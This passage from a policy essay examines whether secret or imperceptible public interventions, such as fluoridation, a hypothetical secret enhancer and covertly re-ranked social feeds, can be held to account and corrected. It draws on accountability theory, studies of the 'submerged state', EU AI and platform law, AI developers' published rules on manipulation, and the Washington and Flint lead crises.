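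But all these replies depend on the secret coming out. The programme and the deception are the same in every row of the table, and secrecy changes from a net loss to a net gain only because the officials get better at hiding the programme. They could improve their chances further by telling fewer people, keeping no records and discrediting anyone who asks questions. Each of these steps would protect the public's trust while making the officials less worthy of it. If they could hide the programme perfectly, no trust would be lost and the objection would no longer apply.

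Most people who object to a secret enhancer would probably still object if told that nobody would ever find out. Their objection must then be at least partly about something other than the risk to trust, such as the lack of consent or the fact that nobody outside the programme could question the people running it.

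## Whether anyone can be held to account for what people do not see

If a programme stays secret, nobody loses trust because of it, but outsiders also cannot question the people who keep it secret. Making the programme public only partly solves this, because people still cannot perceive whether those in charge are running it well.

### What holding someone to account involves

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. (He is not the Luc Bovens who wrote about nudges.) The relationship has three steps:

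1. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. The forum can question the actor, both about the facts and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The consequences can be as mild as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman might expose waste, for example, and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. But Bovens thinks some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing out information. He also does not count publishing information as accountability, since a council can publish figures that nobody in particular has the job of examining.

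Accountability for a secret intervention fails at the first step because nobody knows there is anything to ask about. If an intervention is public but imperceptible, accountability is more likely to fail at the second step. Passengers who waited 40 minutes for a bus can contradict a company that claims its buses run on time, but residents can't contradict a council's claims about fluoride from their own experience, so they depend on the council for the facts they would need to question it.

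The superintendent of the water system in Richmond, Vermont, kept fluoride below the recommended level for years because he doubted the recommendation. Residents found out in September 2022, after he told a town commission, and he resigned the next month. The policy was public and the superintendent had to answer to the town, but people who drank the water had noticed nothing that would make them ask about the fluoride.

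Bovens describes democracy as a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials, and each can demand an account from the next. If voters have nothing to react to, representatives have less reason to question ministers on their behalf.

### Benefits that people do not credit to government

In *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, Mettler and Koch (2012) draw on the political scientist Paul Pierson, who argued that the public will respond to a policy only if people notice an outcome and can trace it to government. Many American benefits are hard to trace to government. For example, the government lets people with mortgages pay less tax instead of sending them a cheque. Mettler calls benefits that arrive through the tax system or private organisations the "submerged state".

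In a 2008 survey of Americans, 57% said they had never used "a government social program". The interviewers then asked about 21 specific programmes. About 95% of the people who had said no turned out to have used at least one, and they had used 3.8 on average. Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) reproduces some of Mettler's results for individual programmes, including the figure for student loans below.

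| Benefit | Share of its users who said they had never used a government social program |
|---|---|
| Tax-free savings accounts for education | 64% |
| Tax deduction for mortgage interest | 60% |
| Student loans | 53% |
| Social Security pensions and survivors' benefits | 45% |
| Medicare | 41% |
| Subsidised housing | 27% |
| Food stamps | 25% |

People who had to deal with the government often to get a benefit were the most likely to acknowledge it. But their answers depended on more than what they knew. Mettler and Koch treat the answers as perceptions, because many Americans associate the words "government social program" with poverty and dependence. A homeowner may know that her tax deduction comes from the government and still not call it a social program. Among people who had received the same benefits, the predicted chance of saying yes was 31% for extreme conservatives and 54% for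 extreme liberals.

Mettler and Koch also tried to separate the effect of the benefits from the kind of people who receive them, by using income and other factors to predict how many direct and submerged benefits each person had received. People with more predicted direct benefits were more likely to say they had used a social program, while people with more predicted submerged benefits were more likely to say they had not. This assumes that income affects people's answers only through the benefits they receive, which is doubtful because richer people may also be less willing to think of themselves as users of a social program.

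Even so, the survey suggests that governments should expect little credit for benefits people cannot perceive. The homeowner sees a smaller tax bill and only has to work out who reduced it, but someone whose tooth did not decay sees no change to trace back to anyone.

People who gain a lot from a submerged benefit often know about it. In *Why Americans Can't See Government*, Mettler writes that the richest 15% of earners received more than two-thirds of the value of the mortgage deduction, and that groups who gain from such benefits lobby to keep them while most citizens know little about them. The same could happen with a re-ranked feed, because campaign managers who watch their audience figures every day would probably notice a change long before ordinary users did, and could press the platform to adjust it in their favour.

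### What people do with information

Mettler also tested whether information changes people's opinions. *Revealing the "Hidden Welfare State"* (Guardino and Mettler, 2020) reports an online experiment from February 2008 in which participants said whether they supported several tax breaks, including the mortgage deduction. They then answered unrelated questions about sport and entertainment, read a short description of each policy, and gave their opinion again. Some descriptions included who received most of the money.

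After reading the information, many people who had at first expressed no opinion formed one. People on low and moderate incomes became less likely to support the mortgage deduction once they learned that most of it went to households with incomes of $100,000 or more. Mettler concludes in *Revealing the Submerged State* that people would hold different opinions if they regularly received this kind of information. The experiment can't show whether the changes would last, because it measured opinions immediately after people read the information.

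Support tended to rise when participants learned how the tax breaks worked and what they were for, but not who gained most. An official could therefore describe a policy truthfully and still make it more popular by omitting a fact that would have reduced support.

Since 2014, the British government has sent taxpayers a summary of how it spends their money. Stanley and Hartman (2018), in *Tax preferences, fiscal transparency, and the meaning of welfare*, found that changing the categories in such a summary, especially what counts as "welfare", changed how much people supported state spending. Whoever writes such an account can influence how people judge the government, and this is a greater danger when readers cannot check the account against anything they have seen.

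Governments can also show people the work itself. Boston has an app for reporting problems such as potholes. Buell, Porter and Norton (2021), in *Surfacing the Submerged State*, found that users who received photographs of city workers dealing with their requests submitted 60% more requests over the next 13 months than users who did not. In another study, residents who saw a website displaying requests and the city's efforts to meet them became 14% more trusting and 12% more supportive of the government.

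Some residents also saw the growing backlog of requests that the city had failed to meet. They were neither more nor less trusting than people who had seen nothing. It is reassuring that full disclosure did no worse than silence, but a city that wanted to be trusted would do best to show the repairs and leave out the backlog. Such an omission is fairly easy to detect with potholes, because residents can see the ones that remain. But if a platform published examples of vicious posts it had demoted, nobody outside would know how many reasonable posts it had also demoted.

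### Prevention and rescue

Spending on natural disasters allows a direct comparison between help that people see and harm they are spared. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004. It adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide changes in each election year.

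Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, giving it about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote in a county when relief spending there rose from $1 to $10 per person. By this estimate, one additional vote cost about $27,000. Voters gave no detectable reward for preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, even when a project began and ended within a single presidential term.

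Healy and Malhotra then estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. On average, 1% of the spending was $6.7 million and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within one cycle. Because the protection lasts beyond that cycle, they put the total saving at about $15 for each dollar, assuming an interest rate of 4% and that the protection loses 6% of its value each year.

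The standard error of the main estimate implies that a dollar could prevent between about $1.60 and $13 of damage in one cycle. The estimate is also an average for the projects that the government chose to fund, so the next dollar would save less if officials had already funded the most useful ones. Even so, the government seems to have been moving money in the wrong direction. It spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election, and only 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election.

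Invisibility may be only part of the explanation. Most relief consisted of payments to individuals, while most preparedness spending went to public goods, so voters may have preferred money paid to them directly. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that voters cannot easily compare a disaster with the worse one that would have happened without the preparations.

Other research suggests that voters do care about prevention. Washington University in St. Louis' *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino, who attribute opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information about its advantages, not a lack of experience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study that found more public interest in preparedness than legislators typically expect. These findings are compatible with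 the election results, because a voter may favour flood defences when a researcher asks about them and still not know, on election day, whether the president paid for any in her county.

### How this affects officials

An official who cares only about votes has little reason to fund prevention, but one who also cares about health has a reason to provide it quietly. Suppose 200 people in a town dislike fluoride enough to vote against the council, and 50 value it enough to vote for the council. The council would lose a net 150 votes by running the programme openly, but if it ran the programme secretly, it could provide the same health benefit and lose no votes until somebody found out.

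The council could also announce the programme and then neglect it. If the dosing equipment breaks and repairs are expensive, the council can save the money and keep the 50 votes, because its supporters cannot tell that the fluoride has gone. Voters who do not notice a benefit are also unlikely to notice when it fails, so officials can escape blame for neglecting a programme for the same reason that they get no credit for running it well.

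Voters can therefore judge such help by its results only if somebody publishes those results. Most voters would never read a survey of children's teeth, but a newspaper or an opposition councillor could read one.

### Experts who answer for the public

If voters can't judge an intervention themselves, they can have a specialised body judge it for them. Central banks are the most promising model, because many democracies let unelected experts set interest rates even though few people can tell what a change in rates has done for them.

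The Bank of England has set interest rates since 1997. The government tells it what to aim for, currently inflation of 2%, and the Office for National Statistics measures inflation. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Members of Parliament question the officials who set the rates. The government cannot easily dismiss the governor, but it can change the target, decline to reappoint other members of the rate-setting committee, and overrule the committee in extreme economic circumstances.

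This case includes all of Bovens's steps, although the consequences are fairly weak. When inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the governor had to explain it in public. The Bank later commissioned the American economist Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting, and he published a critical report in 2024.

The arrangement works as well as it does partly because the Bank has one main target and somebody else measures it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate to independent agencies only if they can set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor, and should not delegate major choices about values. Shoppers also notice prices, so they know when monetary policy is worth asking about, even though they may not understand it.

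An independent agency for fluoride could meet Tucker's conditions fairly easily, since the legislature could specify a concentration and a public laboratory could measure it. An agency for reducing political hostility would find this harder, because someone would have to make value judgments about how much hostility is too much and when harsh criticism is justified. The agency could at least leave a random group of consenting users with an ordinary feed and have outside statisticians compare them with users whose feeds were changed, so that someone could see the effect.

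Supporters of a secret enhancer might propose that a closed committee of legislators question its administrators, as such committees question intelligence agencies. Bovens's definition allows this, because it does not require the forum to be the general public. Such a committee would be better than no oversight, but it would depend on the administrators for most of its information, and could not ask outside scientists to check that information or tell voters what it had found. The United States Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2014 that the CIA had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the detention and interrogation of prisoners. That committee had millions of documents to check the CIA's claims against. The overseers of Crutchfield's programme would have much less to check claims against, because the programme would keep the enhancer out of people's health records.

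### Canada's register of government AI

Governments have started to publish registers of the AI systems they use, so that people can find out about software they never see. Canada released its first national register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, which came from 42 of the country's more than 200 federal departments and agencies.

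About 86% of the systems are for government employees. Members of the public may feel the effects of these systems without using them, so the register could be their only way of learning that a system exists. Entries give the system's name, purpose, developer, main users, capabilities and data sources, though about a quarter leave the data sources unspecified.

Das and colleagues found that the entries rarely cover how employees learn to use a system, how free they are to disregard it, or how often it makes mistakes. One border agency tool, which helps identify high-risk travellers, draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. A traveller who reads the entry cannot tell whether an officer has to act on a match, so she doesn't know whether to question the officer's judgement or the software.

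Das and colleagues studied what the register contains, not how officials work, so these omissions do not prove that anything is wrong inside the departments. The researchers also interpreted the entries themselves and did not calculate how often their judgements agreed. Employees may have received training that the register leaves out, but people outside government have only the entries to judge by. Das and colleagues cite a project that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

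A register's definition of AI determines what people can find in it. Canadian immigration officers use a tool called Chinook to process visa applications, but the register does not list it by name. The immigration department has said Chinook does not use AI, so the omission may be correct. But an applicant who is refused a visa has reason to care how software influenced the decision, whether or not the software counts as AI.

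The register mostly helps with the first of Bovens's steps. To help with the others, each entry could name the official responsible, explain how to challenge a decision, and report the results of the latest independent review. Das and colleagues warn that without such changes, a register may offer "visibility without contestability".

### What European law covers

The European Union has the most detailed rules on hidden influence by AI. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system when all of the following are true:

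- it uses subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition excludes much of what this debate is about. A system could influence people without their knowledge, impair their ability to decide, and change what they do, and still fall outside the ban if it was unlikely to cause significant harm. The Act has no exception for good intentions, so a well-meant system likely to cause such harm would be illegal.

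The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, confirm this reading. Their example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking and live more healthily. The Commission considers the chatbot unlikely to cause significant harm, because any stress and discomfort users may feel while quitting is temporary and outweighed by the gain to their health. The example does not depend on whether users agreed to the subliminal techniques. The guidelines do not bind courts, but on this point they come close to the view that a real benefit is enough.

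There is a reasonable case for the harm condition. A ban with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, should not catch every advertisement or video game that uses a psychological trick. A practice that escapes the ban may still break other laws, such as those on consumer protection or personal data. But people who object to hidden help often do so because they think nobody had the right to give it, rather than because it harmed them, and Article 5(1)(a) gives them no way to complain on that ground.

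The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the Act require providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a way that computers can detect. Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions or sort them by biometric data must tell those people. Organisations must also label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers whose generative systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add the markings.

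Article 50 requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, but not what the AI is for. A chatbot could tell users that it is an AI system without telling them that it is designed to make them feel more warmly toward their political opponents. Article 50 doesn't cover a system that only re-ranks other people's posts, because such a system does not talk to anyone or generate anything.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is more useful for the feed. Under Article 27, platforms' terms and conditions must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily. The largest platforms must also offer at least one ranking that isn't based on profiling the user.

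A platform that made hostility an important factor in ranking and told nobody would therefore probably break EU law, even if the change only did good. But it could argue that hostility was only one of hundreds of minor factors, and users could not easily prove otherwise. It would also not have to tell a reader which posts it had moved. The table compares these rules with the protections for authors in Article 17 of the same law.

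| Rule | What it does | Would it cover a feed secretly re-ranked to reduce hostility? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that do significant harm or are likely to | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Requires disclosure of chatbots, synthetic content and emotion recognition | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their rankings | Yes, if hostility is a main parameter |
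| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Requires platforms to give authors reasons when they demote posts as illegal or against the rules | Only if the platform treats hostile posts as breaking its rules |

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act might go further. It forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, even if no harm results. It is less clear whether the order of posts in a feed counts as part of the interface's design.

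National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office enforces them in some cases. The Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Such access matters for benefits that people cannot perceive, because researchers with good data may be the only outsiders able to tell what a feed is doing.

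### Rules that developers write for themselves

Some AI companies publish their own rules on influence, which are stricter than Article 5(1)(a) in that they do not generally depend on harm. Anthropic's constitution for its AI system Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their ability to reason, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when this is accurate and relevant. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

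This resembles the publicity principle that Thaler and Sunstein proposed for governments. The test can discourage hidden influence, but the model has to apply it to itself, and nobody has to disclose anything to the user. Under another passage, businesses using Claude cannot have it manipulate users against their interests. Taken alone, that wording might let a business manipulate users for the users' own good, but the general rule against manipulation has no such exception.

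The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and emphasising viewpoints selectively. If a company used a model to make users calmer, the agenda would be the company's, so this rule might not apply. A separate rule prohibits persuasive political content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. That would probably cover a chatbot that tailored its arguments to each user's weaknesses to make them friendlier towards the other party.

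Both documents are mainly about how a model behaves in conversation, so they have little to do with a re-ranked feed. In Piccardi and colleagues' system, the language model labelled posts and other software reordered them. A model could follow every rule about honesty towards users while a platform secretly used the model's labels to influence those users.

The companies enforce these rules themselves, by training and testing their models and by setting conditions for business customers. Because the rules are published, outsiders can judge the companies against them, and a consumer protection agency might act if a company's promises misled the public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies signed in 2025, also commits developers of the most capable models to assessing the risk of "harmful manipulation", though this again excludes influence that does people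 good. Otherwise, the company is both the actor and the forum in Bovens's sense. A user who suspects that a chatbot is steering her can complain, but the company holds the instructions and test results she would need to prove it.

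## Whether hidden interventions make mistakes harder to find and undo

Holding people to account restrains those who abuse their power, but a society also has to correct the mistakes of competent, well-meaning people. A water supplier may choose an additive that harms a few people nobody thought to test it on, or a platform's model may start demoting complaints about the police. To correct such a mistake, somebody has to notice it, trace its cause, report it, contest the policy and get the policy reversed.

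### The person who wears the shoe

The philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts cannot govern well without hearing from the people they govern. He was answering writers such as the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought ordinary voters knew too little about public affairs to direct them. Dewey wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to mend it. He thought that experts who govern alone lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. Voting and majority rule are crude, he argued, but they make people discuss their troubles, and officials learn from the discussion.

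Dewey's argument can apply even to changes that nobody perceives, where people have no pinch to complain about, because he wanted experts to investigate and publish the facts and citizens to judge what those facts meant for their common concerns. The argument therefore still covers fluoride, since residents can decide what to do about a toxicologist's finding even if they never felt anything. It also counts against the secret enhancer, because its administrators would keep any such findings to themselves.

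Elizabeth Anderson develops Dewey's view in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), where she compares it with two mathematical arguments for collective wisdom. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more reliable than a single voter if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more voters join. The theorem is little help with a hidden intervention, because people who know nothing about it can only guess, and a majority of guessers is no more reliable than one. In the other argument, Lu Hong and Scott Page show that under certain conditions a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals.

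Anderson prefers Dewey's model because it also explains why democracies need discussion before a vote, and elections and protests after it. People in different situations learn different things about a policy, often only after it takes effect. Her example is community forestry groups in South Asia that largely excluded women. Women gathered much of the firewood and knew the forest well, so the groups made rules without some of the best information available.

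Nobody asked those women what they knew. People affected by an imperceptible intervention may have less of this knowledge, but they usually have some. In 1979 an open valve at the waterworks in Annapolis, Maryland, released far too much fluoride into the water supply. Eight patients at a dialysis centre fell ill and one died, because dialysis exposes the blood to much more water than anyone drinks. People in unusual circumstances can feel the effects of a fault that the average resident never would, and the officials in charge may not know who those people are.

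### Popper on complaints and small changes

Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science. *Karl Popper on rewrites*, by the software blogger leontrolski (2022), reproduces a 1940 lecture in which Popper contrasts "Utopian" reformers, who rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, with "piecemeal" reformers, who change one institution at a time. If a new kind of health insurance goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can adjust the scheme. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

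Popper then considers a benevolent dictator, who needs to know whether his measures help but hears few complaints because authoritarian rule discourages criticism. The problem is worse for someone rebuilding a whole society. Large reforms inconvenience many people for years, so he has to ignore many objections, and he will suppress the reasonable ones along with the rest. A ministry running a secret enhancer could have the dictator's problem even if it punished nobody for criticising it, because citizens cannot complain about a programme they have never heard of.

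A secret programme could still be piecemeal. The ministry might begin in one town, compare it with a similar town and withdraw the drug if the results were bad. In one way this would be a better experiment than an open one, since nobody could opt out or act differently because they knew about it. Popper's preference for small changes therefore doesn't rule out secrecy. The ministry would find it harder to meet his demand that reformers look for their own mistakes, because it could only check for effects it had thought of.

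Small changes can also accumulate. Econlib quotes Popper's warning against reforms too complex for anyone to separate causes from effects, but objects that piecemeal reform produced the flawed American health care system. The objection is fair, and it also applies to social media. A platform may test each change to its feed separately and still not know what a hundred of them do together. Outsiders could help work this out if they had a list of the changes.

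### Which step fails

Concealment can cover the effect, the act or the agent, and each kind interrupts correction at a different point.

People don't notice that anything is wrong if they cannot perceive the effect. Routine measurement can make up for this. A laboratory can find lead in water that tastes normal, as long as somebody has a reason to send a sample and knows what to test for.

If people feel the effects of an intervention they don't know about, they blame any problem it causes on something else. Suppose the enhancer made one child in 500 so compliant that she stopped defending herself against bullies. Her parents would see the change, and a doctor might look for depression or trouble at home but could not suspect a drug missing from her records. Researchers could not compare children who had received the drug with children who had not, so nobody could see that the families' problems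 had the same cause.

Sometimes people know what has changed and what effect it had, but not who was responsible. A woman might find that posts about her illness have vanished from several websites and suspect that the sites all use the same filter. She can describe this to a journalist, but she can't appeal to anyone with the power to restore the posts because she doesn't know who runs the filter.

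The last step is reversal. The administrators of a secret programme can stop it at once, without a vote or a public inquiry, but they could not warn the people they had already harmed, or offer them treatment, without revealing what they had done. They would also have a strong motive to decide that an ambiguous result was not a fault.

### How long a fault lasts

A simple model shows how much harm the public might prevent by helping to find faults. Suppose that each year experts have a 0.1 chance of finding a fault in a policy and the public, independently, has a 0.3 chance. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37. If the policy ends as soon as anyone finds the fault, the fault lasts 1/0.37, or about 2.7 years, on average, compared with ten years if only experts can find it. At 5 units of harm a year, the public's help reduces the expected harm from 50 units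 to about 13.5.

A defender of secrecy can answer that the ministry should hire better experts. If those experts had a 40% chance of finding the fault each year, it would last only 2.5 years on average, even without help from the public.

| Who looks for the fault | Yearly chance of finding it | Average duration | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (0.1) and public (0.3) | 0.37 | 2.7 years | 13.5 |
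| Experts alone (0.1) | 0.10 | 10 years | 50 |
| Better experts alone (0.4) | 0.40 | 2.5 years | 12.5 |
| Better experts (0.4) and public (0.3) | 0.58 | 1.7 years | 8.6 |
| Experts who receive no complaints (0.04) | 0.04 | 25 years | 125 |

This concession matters because good secret monitoring could work better than poor open monitoring. But an open programme could also hire the better experts, and it would then do better still, as the fourth row shows.

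The assumption that experts and the public find faults independently is also doubtful. Experts often find faults because people complain. A doctor who reports a strange cluster of symptoms, for example, is passing on what patients told her. If experts who received no complaints had only a 0.04 chance of finding the fault each year, secrecy would lower their chance as well as removing the public's, and the fault would last 25 years on average.

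Dependence can also make the public less useful than the model suggests, because experts and residents may both find the obvious faults quickly and miss the obscure ones. Suppose half of all faults are easy to find, with a yearly chance of detection of 0.19 for experts and 0.59 for the public, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.01 for each group. The average chances are still 0.1 and 0.3, but faults now last about 26 years on average, because the hard ones last about 50. Without the public the average would be about 53 years, so openness still roughly halves it. But for an effect that nobody can feel, most faults are probably hard to find, and publishing the policy will not help much unless somebody also pays for tests.

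The model also leaves out that finding a fault does not always lead to correcting it, and that a public able to stop a harmful policy can also stop a good one.

### Lead in Washington's water

In November 2000 the Washington Aqueduct, the federal body that treats Washington, DC's water, switched its disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, to reduce chlorine by-products that may cause cancer. EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine* estimates that the switch cut these by-products by 47% on average. Residents could not perceive this benefit. Lead, which they couldn't taste, also began to enter the water from old pipes, apparently because chlorine had been maintaining a protective layer inside them. According to Adler (2004), in *Lead*, an estimated 18% of the city's roughly 130,000 homes had lead service pipes.

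Experts noticed the problem fairly soon. Federal law required the city's water utility to test high-risk homes, and required action if too many exceeded 15 parts of lead per billion. Nieman Reports' *Investigating Washington, D.C.'s Water Quality*, by a *Washington Post* journalist who covered the story, reports that more than half of the 53 homes tested in 2002 exceeded the limit. In 2003 the utility tested 6,118 homes, and two-thirds exceeded it. In 157 of them, the water contained more than 300 parts per billion.

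The failure came at the next stages. The utility kept assuring customers in its annual reports that the water was safe, and its brochure about lead was vague. Staff at its regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), saw the brochure before it went out. Some people may have tried to hide the problem earlier. A former utility official said her superiors let her manipulate test results, which they deny, and NRDC's *Lead Coalition Report*, written by campaigners, alleges that the utility illegally discarded high readings in 2000 and 2001.

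One homeowner received his test results months late, found the utility unhelpful, and contacted the *Post*, which published its story on 31 January 2004, more than three years after the switch. The utility then gave out over 30,000 water filters and advised pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children not to drink unfiltered water. Nobody had yet established the cause, but residents could protect themselves once they knew about the lead.

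The cause became clearer that spring. The Aqueduct went back to chlorine for a few weeks every year, and in April 2004 the utility took detailed samples at seven homes with lead pipes before and during the switch. Lead levels were up to ten times lower with chlorine. The EPA cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from so few homes, but the comparison was close to the test Popper recommended, because one part of the system changed while most of it stayed the same. Since the Aqueduct made this switch every year, someone looking for the cause might have noticed the drop in lead earlier.

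The Aqueduct's general manager told The Washington Times (2004) that federal rules prevented a permanent return to chlorine, and that if chloramine had caused the problem, "we didn't know it at the time". The EPA worried that switching back would reduce lead but raise cancer risks across the whole service area. WASA's *2004 Drinking Water*, the utility's annual report, says that in August 2004 the Aqueduct instead began adding orthophosphate, which helps to stop pipes corroding. A consultant had recommended phosphate in the mid-1990s, but the agencies had rejected it, partly because of cost.

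It took longer to work out how much harm the lead had done. *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004* (Guidotti, Calhoun and colleagues, 2007) describes the city's screening programme, which began on 3 February 2004. Of 2,342 young children tested, 65 had blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre, the threshold for intervention at the time. The health department found no evidence that the water had harmed children, according to Science News' *Water-cleanup experiment caused lead poisoning*. But most lead leaves the blood within a few months, and by February many families had stopped drinking tap water.

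*Out of Plumb* describes a 2009 study in which the engineer Marc Edwards, the paediatrician Dana Best and others looked at infants and toddlers instead. They found that high blood lead in the youngest children was more than four times as common in 2001–2003 as in 2000. The University at Buffalo (2016) reported a lecture in which Edwards said that a congressional committee later rejected the more reassuring results of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

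Washington's case is evidence of the risk of relying on experts alone. Experts had noticed the lead by 2002, but the city did little about it until a newspaper reported it to the public. The case is not evidence that secret policies last longer than open ones, because the new disinfectant was on public record. If the disinfectant had been secret too, outside engineers would have had a much harder time explaining the lead.

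### Flint's brown water

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River to save money, and did not treat it to prevent corrosion. Residents noticed almost at once that the water was sometimes brown and smelled bad, and people complained of rashes. In October a General Motors plant stopped using the water because it corroded engine parts. No one could taste the lead in the water, but people could see the water's other effects.

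Officials repeatedly said that the water was safe. In March 2015 Flint's city council voted to return to Detroit's supply, but the emergency manager appointed by the state to run the city refused. In July a state spokesman said that anyone worried about lead in the water could relax.

Residents worked with Edwards and his team to collect samples from more than 250 homes. The Milbank Memorial Fund notes that the researchers called them "citizen scientists" and that the work would have been impossible without them. A local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, then showed that high blood lead had become more common among Flint's children. The city went back to Detroit's water in October 2015, after more than a year of concern, according to George Washington University's *Drinking Water and Lead Service Lines*.

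Flint's residents noticed that something was wrong with their water, which Washington's residents had no chance of doing, but they lacked the power to make anyone act. Edwards claimed in his Buffalo lecture that state and federal officials knew how toxic the water was throughout those 18 months. He was one of their leading critics, but even on a kinder view, the officials dismissed complaints that should have made them test the water properly.

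The change in Flint's water supply lasted about 18 months, whereas Washington's residents drank leaded water for more than three years before they heard of it. Two cities with different problems cannot establish a general rule. But Flint is evidence against treating residents and experts as independent detectors, because the experts proved the problem with samples that residents supplied. It also shows that noticing a problem is not enough to get it fixed when people cannot remove those in charge.

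### What openness has done for fluoride

Fluoridation has been public since it began in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1945. People cannot feel it working, but they have argued about it for eighty years. If openness helps a society correct mistakes about policies people cannot perceive, the history of fluoridation should include some examples.

Too much fluoride in childhood leaves white marks on the teeth, and these marks became more common as toothpaste and other sources of fluoride spread. In 2015 the United States government changed its recommended dose for drinking water from a range of 0.7 to 1.2 milligrams per litre to a single figure of 0.7.

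Researchers have also found that the benefit of fluoridation has shrunk. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, estimated in 2015 that fluoridation prevented decay in about 1.8 baby teeth per child, but most of the studies dated from before fluoride toothpaste was common. Its 2024 update examined newer evidence separately. In two studies of 2,908 children, the estimated benefit was about a quarter of a tooth, and the uncertainty was large enough to include no benefit. The policy had become less useful because people's habits had changed, and residents could not have discovered this by looking at their own teeth.

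The evidence of possible harm is more disputed. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, concluded with moderate confidence that exposure to water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. Fluoridated American water contains about half that much, 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the programme said it had too little data to judge whether that level has any effect on IQ.

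A month later, in a case brought by campaigners, the federal judge Edward Chen ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams posed an "unreasonable risk" under the law on toxic substances. He thought the margin between the exposures that seem harmful and those people receive was too small, though he did not find it certain that fluoridated water harms anyone. He ordered the EPA to respond, and the agency appealed in January 2025.

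In November 2025, however, the sociologist John Robert Warren and colleagues reported that American teenagers who had probably grown up with fluoridated water did slightly better on school tests than those who had not. They estimated exposure from where people went to school, so the result does not establish that fluoride improves cognition, but it is hard to reconcile with a large harm at ordinary doses.

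Utah and Florida banned adding fluoride to drinking water while the dispute continued. Utah's ban took effect in May 2025 and Florida's in July. Legislators could reasonably have cited the smaller modern benefit, or argued that people should choose fluoride for themselves. But the toxicology report does not establish harm at the level the states were using, so anyone who cited it as proof of such harm was mistaken.

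The city council of Calgary, Canada, ended water fluoridation in 2011, when the equipment was due for costly repairs. Lindsay McLaren and colleagues later compared seven-year-olds there with those in Edmonton, which had kept fluoridation. In 2018–19, 64.8% of the Calgary children had decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55.1% in Edmonton. Other differences between the cities may explain part of the gap. In 2021, 62% of Calgary voters supported bringing fluoride back, and the city resumed fluoridation in June 2025.

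Calgary could make its mistake, if it was one, because the policy was public and councillors could end it. Openness also helped the city discover and reverse the mistake, since everyone knew which city had fluoride and which did not. But this took 14 years, and a generation of children had more tooth decay in the meantime. A secret programme would have prevented that, as long as its officials were right about fluoride and noticed if that changed.

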